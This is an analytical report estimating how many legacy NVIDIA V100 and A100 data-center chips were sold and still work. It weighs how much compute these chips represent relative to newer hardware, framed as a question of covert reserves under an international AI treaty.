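# Older data-center AI chips as a hidden compute reserve under an international AI treaty

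## The older chips and the units used to compare them

A data-center accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. While an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, an accelerator applies the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for drawing images. NVIDIA, a US company, accounts for over 90 percent of data-center GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

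The older chips that matter most here are two NVIDIA models, the V100, launched in 2017, and the A100, launched in May 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts 85 notable AI models that used the A100 and 68 that used the V100, the two highest counts for any chip in its data. Their successor, the H100, came out in 2022. In this report, "legacy accelerators" means data-center accelerators from the generations before the H100.

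Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model. Over weeks or months, the chips repeatedly pass text or other data through a network, measure its errors and adjust its parameters. Inference is using a model to answer a question or carry out a task. The two now overlap, since much recent training has the model generate answers for a program to score. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A frontier run is about as large as the largest known at the time, so a cluster that could manage one in 2020 may be far too small for one today.

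### Why agreements count chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits on AI and observes that most rely on controlling hardware. Chips are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy onto a disk and carry across a border. Thousands of chips need a building, electricity and cooling, and they come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow a new chip from the factory to the rack and, in the worst case, halt production.

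Chips sold before a treaty are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding the existing chips that remain outside. Existing chips enter the system mostly through the declarations states make when they join. A state could leave some chips off its list, and there would be no tracking record to reveal the omission of a V100 bought in 2018. A stock of working but undeclared chips is called a covert reserve. Even among recent AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten find hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Records of older sales are thinner. The NVIDIA estimates in Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, begin only in 2022.

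Legacy accelerators also pose a difficulty for verification schemes that would use security features inside the chip to check what it is doing. NVIDIA describes the H100 as the first accelerator with confidential computing, hardware protections that isolate a workload and secure it against tampering. The V100 and A100 predate the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude older chips without built-in security from part of their analysis, and leave open whether externally attached equipment could do the same job.

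Two facts reduce this worry. If a treaty tracked all new production, a covert reserve of old chips could only shrink, because chips would fail and nobody would replace them. Computing power has also grown so fast that, by Epoch AI's estimate, chips shipped in the last two years would provide a large majority of the world's total even if no chip ever wore out. A very large number of old chips can therefore be a small share of the total. The size of that share depends on how much one chip can do and how that is measured.

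### What the datasheets give

A modern accelerator gets most of its speed from tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. NVIDIA introduced them with the V100, which has 640. In one tick of the chip's clock, each core multiplies two 4-by-4 tables of 16-bit numbers and adds a third table, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together, the cores perform 81,920 operations per tick. At roughly 1.5 billion ticks a second, that is about 125 trillion operations a second (125 TFLOP/s), the peak speed on the datasheet.

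Chips can handle numbers in several formats, and halving the number of bits per number usually doubles the speed. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision. FP8 is an 8-bit format that also represents fractions, and INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers.

The table gives the chips' main specifications, taken from NVIDIA's datasheets for the V100 (NVIDIA, 2019), the A100 (NVIDIA, 2021) and the Blackwell-generation B200 (NVIDIA, 2026), and from its product page for the H100. All figures are for the versions mounted on a server board with fast links to neighboring chips. The B200 column describes the chip sold in NVIDIA's GB200 racks; the version for ordinary eight-chip servers is about 10 percent slower and is rated at 1,000 watts.

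| | V100 | A100 40 GB | A100 80 GB | H100 | B200 (in GB200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Peak dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 125, FP16 only | 312 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | none in tensor cores | 624, INT8 only | 624, INT8 only | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 186 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,555 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
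| Chip-to-chip link, NVLink (GB/s) | 300 | 600 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum rated power (W) | 300 | 400 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |

A "dense" figure assumes that the chip skips no calculations. From the A100 onward, tensor cores can skip some of them if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, and NVIDIA then quotes twice the speed. Ordinary training does not meet that condition. NVIDIA's H100 page gives a headline BF16 figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which assumes these zeros. Supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists the dense figure, 989.4, in his reference notes. Comparing the A100's dense 312 with the H100's headline figure would make the newer chip seem six times as fast, but it is about three times as fast when both are measured by their dense BF16 figures.

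Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Across NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Older chips therefore lag less on work that mostly moves data. An 80 GB A100 has 61 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth but only 32 percent of its FP16 speed.

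The figures in the NVLink row include traffic in both directions and apply only within a group of linked chips, which can be up to 16 for the A100 and is 72 in a GB200 rack. Rated power is roughly the most a chip can draw continuously. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws about twice as much power as its chips combined, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

### H100-equivalents and what the number format does to them

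Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) to add them up. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. It chose 8-bit formats because it understands that major AI labs now use them widely for both training and inference. A B200 in a GB200 rack counts as about 2.5 H100e on this measure.

For an A100, the same division gives 624 / 1,979, or about 0.32. The 16-bit speeds give the same ratio (312 / 989). But the A100's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers only, so the chip has no format to match FP8. If a developer trains in FP8 on H100s, an A100 would normally do the same job in BF16, and the right comparison is 312 / 1,979, or about 0.16. A million A100s would then be worth 160,000 H100s rather than 320,000.

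The V100 counts as about 0.13 of an H100 (125 / 989) if both chips work in FP16, and 0.06 if the H100 works in FP8. A comparison of the two older chips by ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing center, shows that the V100's tensor cores handle only FP16, so Epoch AI's 8-bit measure does not fit the V100 well. A training recipe written for BF16 also needs changes before it will run on these cores at full speed.

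Comparing chips by their speed at whole-number (INT8) arithmetic can even reverse the ranking. NVIDIA cut back the INT8 hardware in its Blackwell Ultra chips, and Lockwood lists the version in GB300 racks at only 165 trillion dense INT8 operations a second. On this measure, an A100 is almost four times as fast as a chip launched five years after it. Nobody would compare the two chips for training this way, but the reversal is a reason to distrust any H100-equivalent figure given without its number format.

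US export controls use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its INT8 speed gives the same product. The V100 scores 2,000, the H100 about 15,800 and the B200 40,000. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines the H100-equivalent by TPP instead of 8-bit speed, which makes no difference for most chips.

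The choice of number format changes the comparison for chips with unusually fast low-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip whose 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, rather than the expected two times. Its TPP is 56,000 at 4-bit and 36,000 at 8-bit. If a training run uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the 4-bit score exaggerates the new chip's lead over older ones.

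TPP thresholds also determine which chips are counted. The first US controls, in October 2022, applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s, and the A100 only just meets both thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that no NVIDIA data-center GPU released before 2019 falls under the 2022 rules or the stricter ones of January 2025. Dean likewise leaves out chips below a TPP of 4,000, a floor he set just below the A100. A million V100s would add nothing to his totals, even though they have the FP16 arithmetic of about 126,000 H100s. US export law still uses TPP. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, allows case-by-case review of some exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000. A treaty that borrowed its definitions from export law could unintentionally leave out the V100.

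### From chips to training compute

H100-equivalents describe what a stock of chips could do per second. To compare that stock with a training run, one needs a total:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run uses for useful model arithmetic. It is always well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The datasheet speed is also based on a boost clock, which Del Sozzo and colleagues note a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it runs too hot. Dean assumes 40 percent utilization in his projections, a convenient round figure for a first calculation.

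Take one A100 running in BF16 for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

1 × 312 trillion × 0.40 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.1e21 FLOP

The notation 1.1e21 means 1.1 times 10 to the 21st power. On the same assumptions, a V100 delivers about 4.3e20 FLOP in FP16. An H100 delivers 3.4e21 in BF16 and 6.8e21 in FP8, and a B200 delivers about 1.7e22 in FP8. One B200 training in FP8 can therefore replace 16 A100s or 40 V100s, if it reaches the same utilization. In BF16 it would replace only eight A100s.

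An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one operation in this formula. The estimate therefore has to use the peak speed for the run's actual number format, or it can be wrong by a factor of two even without other sources of error.

A run of 1e25 FLOP would need about 9,300 A100s for 100 days, or half as many for 200 days. With V100s it would need about 23,000 for 100 days. These figures assume 40 percent utilization; at 30 percent, the A100 cluster would grow to about 12,400 chips. The formula also assumes that 10,000 chips do exactly 10,000 times the work of one, which holds only if the model fits across their memories and the links between them are fast enough. Otherwise utilization falls, and 40 percent is too high an estimate for the older chips.

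## Sales records: how many V100s and A100s were sold

NVIDIA does not routinely disclose how many chips it sells, but it reports its data-center revenue every quarter. Anyone who knows which chips customers were buying, and at what price, can estimate the number sold from that revenue. Epoch AI has published two such estimates. They start from nearly the same revenue and agree closely on the number of H100s, but for 2022 and 2023 one gives about twice as many A100s as the other.

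### A count from the chips in known clusters

The first estimate, from 2025, was part of a study of how fast NVIDIA's installed computing power was growing. Epoch AI had a dataset of AI supercomputers listing when each began operating and how many chips of which type it held. For each quarter, the calculation went roughly like this:

1. Count the new chips of each type in the known clusters, and remove the chips of clusters that closed or switched to newer hardware.
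2. Multiply each count by a price, which starts at the launch price and falls by 30 percent a year.
3. Compare the result with what NVIDIA earned from chips three months earlier, since chips take time to install. Epoch AI puts chips at 80 percent of data-center revenue and networking equipment at the rest.
4. Scale up the counts to match that revenue. The known clusters explain only about a fifth of it, so each chip in the dataset stands for about five.
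5. Multiply by the chip's dense FP16 speed and subtract an allowance for chips that have failed.

Suppose the known clusters added only A100s in some quarter, 20,000 of them at $10,000 each, for a total of $200 million. If NVIDIA earned $1 billion from chips in the matching quarter, the estimate is 100,000 A100s. It would be the same if the clusters had added any other number of A100s. When one chip makes up nearly all of the mix, the method reduces to dividing revenue by price, so any error in the price directly causes an error in the count.

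Epoch AI publishes the results in FLOP/s for each chip generation, which can be converted to a number of chips by dividing by the speed of one chip. Volta, the V100's generation, levels off at 1.1e20 FLOP/s in 2021, equivalent to 880,000 V100s. Ampere, the A100's generation, peaks at 8.9e20 FLOP/s in the second quarter of 2024, equivalent to 2.85 million A100s. These figures are equivalents because a generation can include other, weaker cards. They also exclude chips that Epoch AI assumes had already failed. Adding those back under the same assumption gives sales of roughly 1 million V100s and 3 million A100s.

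The weakest step for old chips is the assumption that unknown clusters had the same mix as known ones. Epoch AI concentrated on sites with at least 1,500 H100-equivalents, which is about 4,800 A100s or 12,000 V100s, and few clusters were that large in the V100's time. Buyers of a few dozen chips may well have preferred something cheaper. NVIDIA launched a small inference card, the T4, in 2018, but the published breakdown has no entry for it, so money spent on T4s is in effect counted as V100 sales.

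The dataset can also count used chips twice when a second owner installs them in a new cluster. Epoch AI argues that second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of total computing power. That limits the error in the total, but a twelfth of the total at the end of 2024 was about 3.3e20 FLOP/s, more than a third of the computing power attributed to Volta and Ampere. The study gives a 90 percent confidence interval only for all NVIDIA chips together (3.6e21 to 4.7e21 FLOP/s), not for each generation.

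### A count from earnings reports and prices

For its *AI Chip Sales* database, released in 2026, Epoch AI replaced the cluster data with NVIDIA's disclosures to investors. NVIDIA reports "compute" revenue separately from networking. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal year 2023 (about February 2022 to January 2023) and $38.9 billion the following year. Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 percent of this revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services.

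It then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' remarks on earnings calls. The A100 dominated until late 2022. By January 2023 NVIDIA was earning much more from the H100 than from the A100, and by September 2023 it described the A100's generation as near its end. A separate line covers the A800, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. NVIDIA sold the A800 from October 2022 until a ban a year later.

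The last step is to divide by an average price. CNBC put a standalone A100 at around $10,000 in 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote "$10k+", and the *Financial Times* gave about $10,000 for the A800. NVIDIA's eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip, but that price included the rest of the server and did not reflect bulk discounts. Epoch AI used a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2022 and 2023.

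Epoch AI lists the results by quarter. Added up, they give:

| | A100 | A800 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 702,000 | 28,000 | 731,000 |
| 2023 | 193,000 | 93,000 | 286,000 |
| Total | 896,000 | 121,000 | 1,017,000 |
| 90% interval for the total | 688,000–1,164,000 | 93,000–158,000 | 781,000–1,321,000 |

The intervals in the last row are the sums of the quarterly bounds, which is right only if the quarterly errors are all in the same direction. That is a fair assumption here because the main uncertainty is the price, and if $12,000 is too low for one quarter, it is probably too low for the others.

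The model can be checked against sales of later chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is 15 percent too low. Epoch AI cites no such disclosure for the A100, and the estimate for that chip is based only on the price range.

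Two simplifications probably make the A100 count too high. First, Epoch AI assumes NVIDIA sold no lesser data-center cards. It notes that this counts revenue from the L40, a cheaper card from the H100's time, as H100 revenue. The same must be true of the A10, A30 and A40, cheaper cards from the A100's time. Second, NVIDIA sold some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue was for cases, processors and power supplies. Epoch AI widened its price range to allow for the servers, but not for the cheaper cards.

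The database starts with the fiscal year that began on January 31, 2022, so it omits all V100 sales before then and about a year and a half of A100 sales.

### Where the two counts part

On the first method, Ampere chips in operation had reached 2.2e20 FLOP/s by the end of 2021, equal to about 0.7 million A100s. Over the next two years the figure rises by another 2.1 million, while the database has about 1.0 million A100s and A800s sold in the same period. The first method counts chips when they start working, however, and the second counts them when NVIDIA sells them. Moving the first series back by the three months that Epoch AI allows for installation gives a fairer comparison:

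| Period of sale | First method (A100-equivalents) | Second method (A100s and A800s) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2021 | 0.99 million | not covered |
| January to September 2022 | 1.38 million | 0.59 million (from February) |
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 0.45 million | 0.40 million |

Almost all of the difference between the two counts comes from the first nine months of 2022. After that, the two methods give nearly the same numbers, although the first subtracts a small amount for failures. Their totals for the next generation, Hopper, also match. The first method gives 3.0e21 FLOP/s of Hopper chips by the end of 2024, equal to 3.03 million H100s, and the database's rows for the H100, H200 and H800 (the H100's version for China) also add up to 3.03 million through September 2024. The difference must therefore come from something specific to the A100 in 2022.

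Price is the most likely cause. For 2022, the first method adds 5.2e20 FLOP/s of Ampere capacity, or 1.67 million A100-equivalents. NVIDIA's data-center revenue in fiscal 2023 was $15.0 billion, and dividing 80 percent of that ($12.0 billion) by the number of chips gives about $7,200 each. The periods do not match exactly, but no plausible adjustment would raise the price to the $10,000 or more that the press was still reporting a year later.

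The low price follows from the rule that prices fall by 30 percent a year. Under this rule, a chip costs 49 percent of its original price two years after launch, so an A100 that cost $15,000 in mid-2020 would cost $7,350 in mid-2022. Epoch AI based the rule on anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years. The rule fits poorly with the later reports. If an A100 cost $10,000 in 2023 after three years of 30 percent declines, it would have cost about $29,000 at launch, more than NVIDIA charged per chip for a complete server.

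Epoch AI tested other rates of price decline, from 10 to 40 percent a year, and found that its results barely changed. The growth trend held, and the total ranged only from 3e21 to 5e21 FLOP/s. But by late 2024, more than three-quarters of that total came from Hopper chips, which were too new for the rule to have cut their prices much. The count of two-year-old A100s is much more sensitive to the assumed rate. At a 10 percent decline, the count for 2022 would fall from 1.67 million to about 1.0 million.

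Two smaller differences explain most of the remaining gap. The first method counts $12.0 billion of chip spending in fiscal 2023, while the second counts about $11 billion after removing networking, software and cloud services. The second also assigns roughly $1.8 billion of its total to early H100 and H800 sales. In the first, no Hopper chips enter service before 2023, so nearly all 2022 spending is assigned to Ampere chips.

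The higher figure might still hold if the cheaper Ampere cards, such as the A40, offered much more arithmetic per dollar than the A100, because the first method measures a whole generation in FLOP/s. But money spent on those cards was not spent on A100s, so the more buyers spent on them, the fewer A100s there are under either method.

### A range for total sales

The best available figure uses the first method up to the end of 2021 and the second from 2022 on. The 30 percent rule introduces less error in the early period, when the average A100 was about a year old. Under that rule, NVIDIA had sold 0.99 million A100-equivalents by December 2021; a 10 percent decline instead gives about 0.74 million. January 2022, which falls between the two sources, adds perhaps 75,000. Adding the database's 1.02 million brings the total to between 1.8 and 2.1 million. Because the cheaper cards lower the true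 number, 1.9 million is a reasonable central estimate.

The lower limit is 1.5 million chips. This comes from adding the smaller early figure to the bottom of the database's interval, which gives about 1.6 million, and subtracting a little for the cheaper cards. The upper limit of 3 million is the first method's result with failed chips added back. It requires an average price near $7,200 in 2022, so it is much less likely than the central figure. It is still a useful ceiling because, for a treaty's inspectors, assuming too few chips would be worse than assuming too many.

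The V100 estimate relies on only the first method, and the price rule affects it more. Nearly half of the V100s in the estimate enter service in 2020, three years after launch, when the rule puts the price at about a third of the original. If prices fell by only 10 percent a year, the same revenue would imply total sales of about 0.5 million V100s instead of about 1 million. Any T4 sales included in that revenue would lower the number further. A central estimate of 0.7 million is little more than a midpoint.

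| Units sold | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.0 million |
| A100 and A800 | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 3.0 million |
| Both, in H100e at 16 bits | 0.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.1 million |

The V100s hardly affect the total in the last row. At the central estimate, they make up more than a quarter of the chips but only about an eighth of the computing power. An error of a few hundred thousand V100s would matter to an inspector counting chips, but it would change the total computing power by only about as much as an error of 100,000 A100s. Neither source separates the A100's 40 GB and 80 GB versions, so the fleet's total memory cannot be calculated from the sales record.

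### The share of world compute

Epoch AI first estimated that Volta and Ampere chips together supplied 99 percent of the computing power of NVIDIA's working data-center chips at the end of 2022, 68 percent a year later, and 23 percent at the end of 2024. The true decline may have been steeper, because that estimate probably includes too many A100s. The older chips' combined computing power rose slightly over those two years, from about 8.5e20 to 9.0e20 FLOP/s, but their share fell because Hopper chips went from nothing to 3.0e21 FLOP/s.

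The contrast is greater when all AI chips are counted, including those from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Around 16 million of that was probably running, if chips take one quarter to install. The same analysis implies that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts capacity growth over the next year at 2.6-fold, which gives roughly 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

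All the V100s and A100s ever sold come to about 2 percent of that total, with a range of 1.7 to 3.5 percent. This estimate assumes that every chip on both sides of the comparison still works and uses 16-bit arithmetic. If the newer chips run in FP8 instead, the central estimate falls to about 1 percent.

The share is still shrinking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly three times the central estimate for the V100 and A100 combined, from only about 800,000 chips. Across all manufacturers, the totals for the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026 imply sales of about 11 million H100e in six months. At that rate, the industry takes about two weeks to sell as much computing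 power as that of every V100 and A100 ever made.

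## Failure studies and rental markets: how many still run

By the central estimate, NVIDIA sold about 1.9 million A100s and 0.7 million V100s. Some have since broken, and owners have retired others that still worked. Estimating how many remain requires both the failure rates logged by operators of large machines and rental prices, which show whether owners still find the old chips worth running.

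### What the failure logs recorded

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs of an earlier generation than the V100. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. Epoch AI takes a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU from this work. In principle, that figure is the total running time of all the GPUs divided by the number of failures.

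Titan's records are hard to reconcile with an average as low as 2.9 years between failures. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed data on the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 had one of the two main kinds of failure: a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct, or a lost connection to the host processor. The other 15,099 (78%) had neither. If GPUs failed at random every 2.9 years on average, only about one in eight would last six years without a failure.

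The 78 percent without a failure is not a six-year survival rate. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, so many left early without a logged failure. Still, 4,220 failures in roughly 100,000 GPU-years is one per 24 GPU-years, and the GPUs installed from 2016 on added only a few more failures.

Titan also had an unusual defect. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards, and the operators had to rework the boards. Lost connections were most common when the chips were around 3.5 years old. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that failures also depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat from each chip's position. Titan is therefore a poor guide to the average V100, but it shows that a hidden flaw can disable thousands of chips after several years of good service.

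The other figure Epoch AI uses comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7 percent of them to GPU problems. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures, which gives:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days / 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or about 9 years per failure

Meta's own percentage implies 246 failures, or an average of nearly 10 years of operation per chip for each failure. These H100s were new, so the log cannot show how chips wear out. It also records stopped jobs, not chips that failed permanently. Only three of the stoppages needed significant work by staff, and automated systems handled the rest.

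The failure rate depends on the operator as well as the chip. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 35 percent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a share of 7.4 percent for a later run on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers had fixed particular failure modes and were isolating faulty chips faster. Despite its interruptions, the later run spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

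### Why a failure is not a retirement

Most GPU errors disrupt an operator's work for hours but don't destroy the chip. When an A100 detects a memory error it cannot correct, it marks the faulty row of memory and swaps in a spare row at the next reset. The user's job usually crashes, but the chip returns to service. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) traces one such error on an H100 that took its server out of use for 19 hours before it accepted new jobs again.

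The study covers 895 days on Delta, a University of Illinois system, and includes 448 A100s. Delta's operators replaced a GPU only if it kept producing faults. By Zeoli's count they replaced six GPUs, and his rates imply that four were A100s, or 0.36 percent of the A100s a year. If that rate held steady, 98 percent would still work after six years.

That is probably too optimistic for the whole stock. With only four replacements, the true rate could easily be twice as high. Delta's A100s were also liquid-cooled, busy only about half the time, and followed for less than two and a half years, so the log would not show any wear that sets in at age six.

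The V100 lacks the A100's spare-row repair, but its memory has also held up well. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years, and that 0.4 percent of them, about 110 chips, had an uncorrectable memory error. That figure excludes failures of other parts. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) describes the two chips' memory errors as similar and finds no strong link between the errors and temperature or workload.

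### The survival calculation

Epoch AI assumes that chip lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The share of chips still working at age *t* is then:

**share working = 1 − Φ((*t* − 5) / 1.5)**

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Under this formula, 75 percent of chips still work at four years, 50 percent at five, 25 percent at six, 9 percent at seven and 0.4 percent at nine.

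The mean of 5 years is roughly the geometric midpoint of the Titan and Llama 3 figures. Epoch AI points out that both are lower bounds on a chip's life, because many failures are not fatal. Their midpoint is therefore likely to be too low. Raising the mean from 3 to 9 years increases Epoch AI's total for all NVIDIA chips at the end of 2024 only from 3e21 to 4e21 FLOP/s, but the choice of mean matters a great deal for the V100 and A100.

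The next table applies the 5-year mean to the A100s in December 2026. It splits the central sales estimate by date of sale and counts each chip's age from installation, three months after sale.

| A100s and A800s sold | Number | Average age (years) | Share working | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2022 | 0.9 million | 5.3 | 42% | 0.38 million |
| February to December 2022 | 0.7 million | 4.2 | 70% | 0.49 million |
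| 2023 | 0.3 million | 3.4 | 86% | 0.26 million |
| Total | 1.9 million | | 59% | 1.1 million |

The V100s are about seven years old on average. Applying the formula to each quarter's installations in Epoch AI's series suggests that 11 percent of the V100s would still be running. Results for all three lifetimes are below, with the range of sales estimates in brackets.

| Mean lifetime | A100s and A800s working | V100s working |
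|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 million (0.3–0.5 million) | 5,000 (4,000–8,000) |
| 5 years | 1.1 million (0.9–1.8 million) | 80,000 (55,000–110,000) |
| 9 years | 1.9 million (1.5–3.0 million) | 0.6 million (0.4–0.9 million) |

The estimated number of A100s still running varies by a factor of six depending on the assumed lifetime. For the V100, the factor is more than 100, because all but the last V100s made have already passed the age at which survival curves that assume shorter lifetimes fall to almost zero.

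### What owners and renters are doing

The rental market shows little sign that A100s are failing as fast as the 5-year curve implies. On that curve, about a quarter of those working at the start of 2026 would have failed by the end of the year.

*CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. An A100 installed in mid-2022 was four years old in mid-2026 and will be seven in mid-2029. On the 5-year curve, it has only a 12 percent chance of lasting that long, so a supplier who believed the curve would need about eight working chips now for each one promised in 2029. The contract is evidence about how long A100s last but not about how many are left, because it could cover a few hundred chips or many thousands.

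Rents are also high enough to make the chips worth running. Zeoli puts the A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in 2026, down from $4.10 at Amazon's launch price in 2020. Power and data-center space cost about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old A100 still rents for around three times what it costs to run.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) tracks A100s that cloud companies offer on demand. Between March and September 2026, the capacity on offer grew by 13 percent, and the share of it that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent. The amount of capacity rented therefore grew by about 37 percent. The spot price, the going rate for immediate use, rose by 20 percent.

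A shortage caused by chip failures could also raise prices and occupancy, but it would not normally increase the capacity offered for rent. However, owners may have moved A100s from their own projects to the rental market, and Ornn warns that its capacity figure does not measure the installed base.

Ornn also compares prices for contracts of different lengths. The five-year A100 price is 80 percent of the one-month price, compared with 44 to 60 percent for the newer Hopper and Blackwell chips. A five-year contract signed in September 2026 would end when the A100 design is more than eleven years old. These long-term prices are analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept, so they are weaker evidence than CoreWeave's signed contract.

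Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its V100 machines in September 2025, eight years after the chip's launch and a month after NVIDIA's main software toolkit dropped support for it. Google shut down its last P100s, the generation before the V100, in September 2026, after nine years. Zeoli, who gives these dates, lists no A100 retirements and says none of the chips were retired because they had stopped working.

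Some V100s are still for rent. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which collects prices from more than 35 providers, listed them from $0.053 an hour in September 2026, when the cheapest A100 cost $0.13. These are the lowest prices on the market, well below typical rents. The V100's price is about 40 percent of the A100's, which is also the ratio of their peak 16-bit speeds. But a V100 is rated to draw three-quarters as much power as an A100, so its owner has a much thinner margin after paying for electricity.

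Research papers show a similar contrast. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers mention each chip, projecting the full year from data to June 1. Mentions of the A100 are flat (up 0.4 percent, to 15,327), while mentions of the V100 fall 34 percent. On the 5-year curve, the number of working chips would fall over the year by about a quarter for the A100 and by more than half for the V100. On the 9-year curve, it would hardly change for the A100 and would fall by less than a tenth for the V100. The A100 figure fits the 9-year curve and the V100 figure falls between the two, but many researchers probably moved to faster chips while their V100s still worked. Papers also come out months after the experiments they describe, so mentions are weak evidence of how many chips survive.

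### The dispute over short economic lives

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating their costs. A company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life raises each year's reported profit. Burry argued that five or six years was too long because NVIDIA releases a new design about every year. According to Tom's Hardware, he estimated the understatement at $176 billion for 2026 to 2028. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect said data-center GPUs last only one to three years, a claim that Zeoli traces to a single online post.

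NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rebooked them at 95 percent of the original price. Both executives benefit if investors believe that chips last, and Kress did not say how many A100s she meant. The CoreWeave contract is better evidence that chips last, because a customer has committed money to it.

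The two sides are partly talking about different things. Burry is arguing about how long a chip earns enough to justify its price, and a chip can lose most of its earning power without breaking. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earns $32,500 after running costs in its first year but only about $12,000 a year by its fourth.

Limited electricity can lead companies to retire chips even sooner. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, gives the example of a newer chip that draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A company that cannot get more electricity would do better to discard its working A100s and use all its power for the new chips. Goedecke says Oak Ridge closed Titan in favor of its successor, Summit, for this reason.

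Burry's view is the more worrying one for a treaty. If the chips physically wore out quickly, a covert reserve would soon disappear by itself. Short economic lives would instead move large numbers of working chips from well-known data centers to owners who are harder to identify.

### Chips sold on, stored or scrapped

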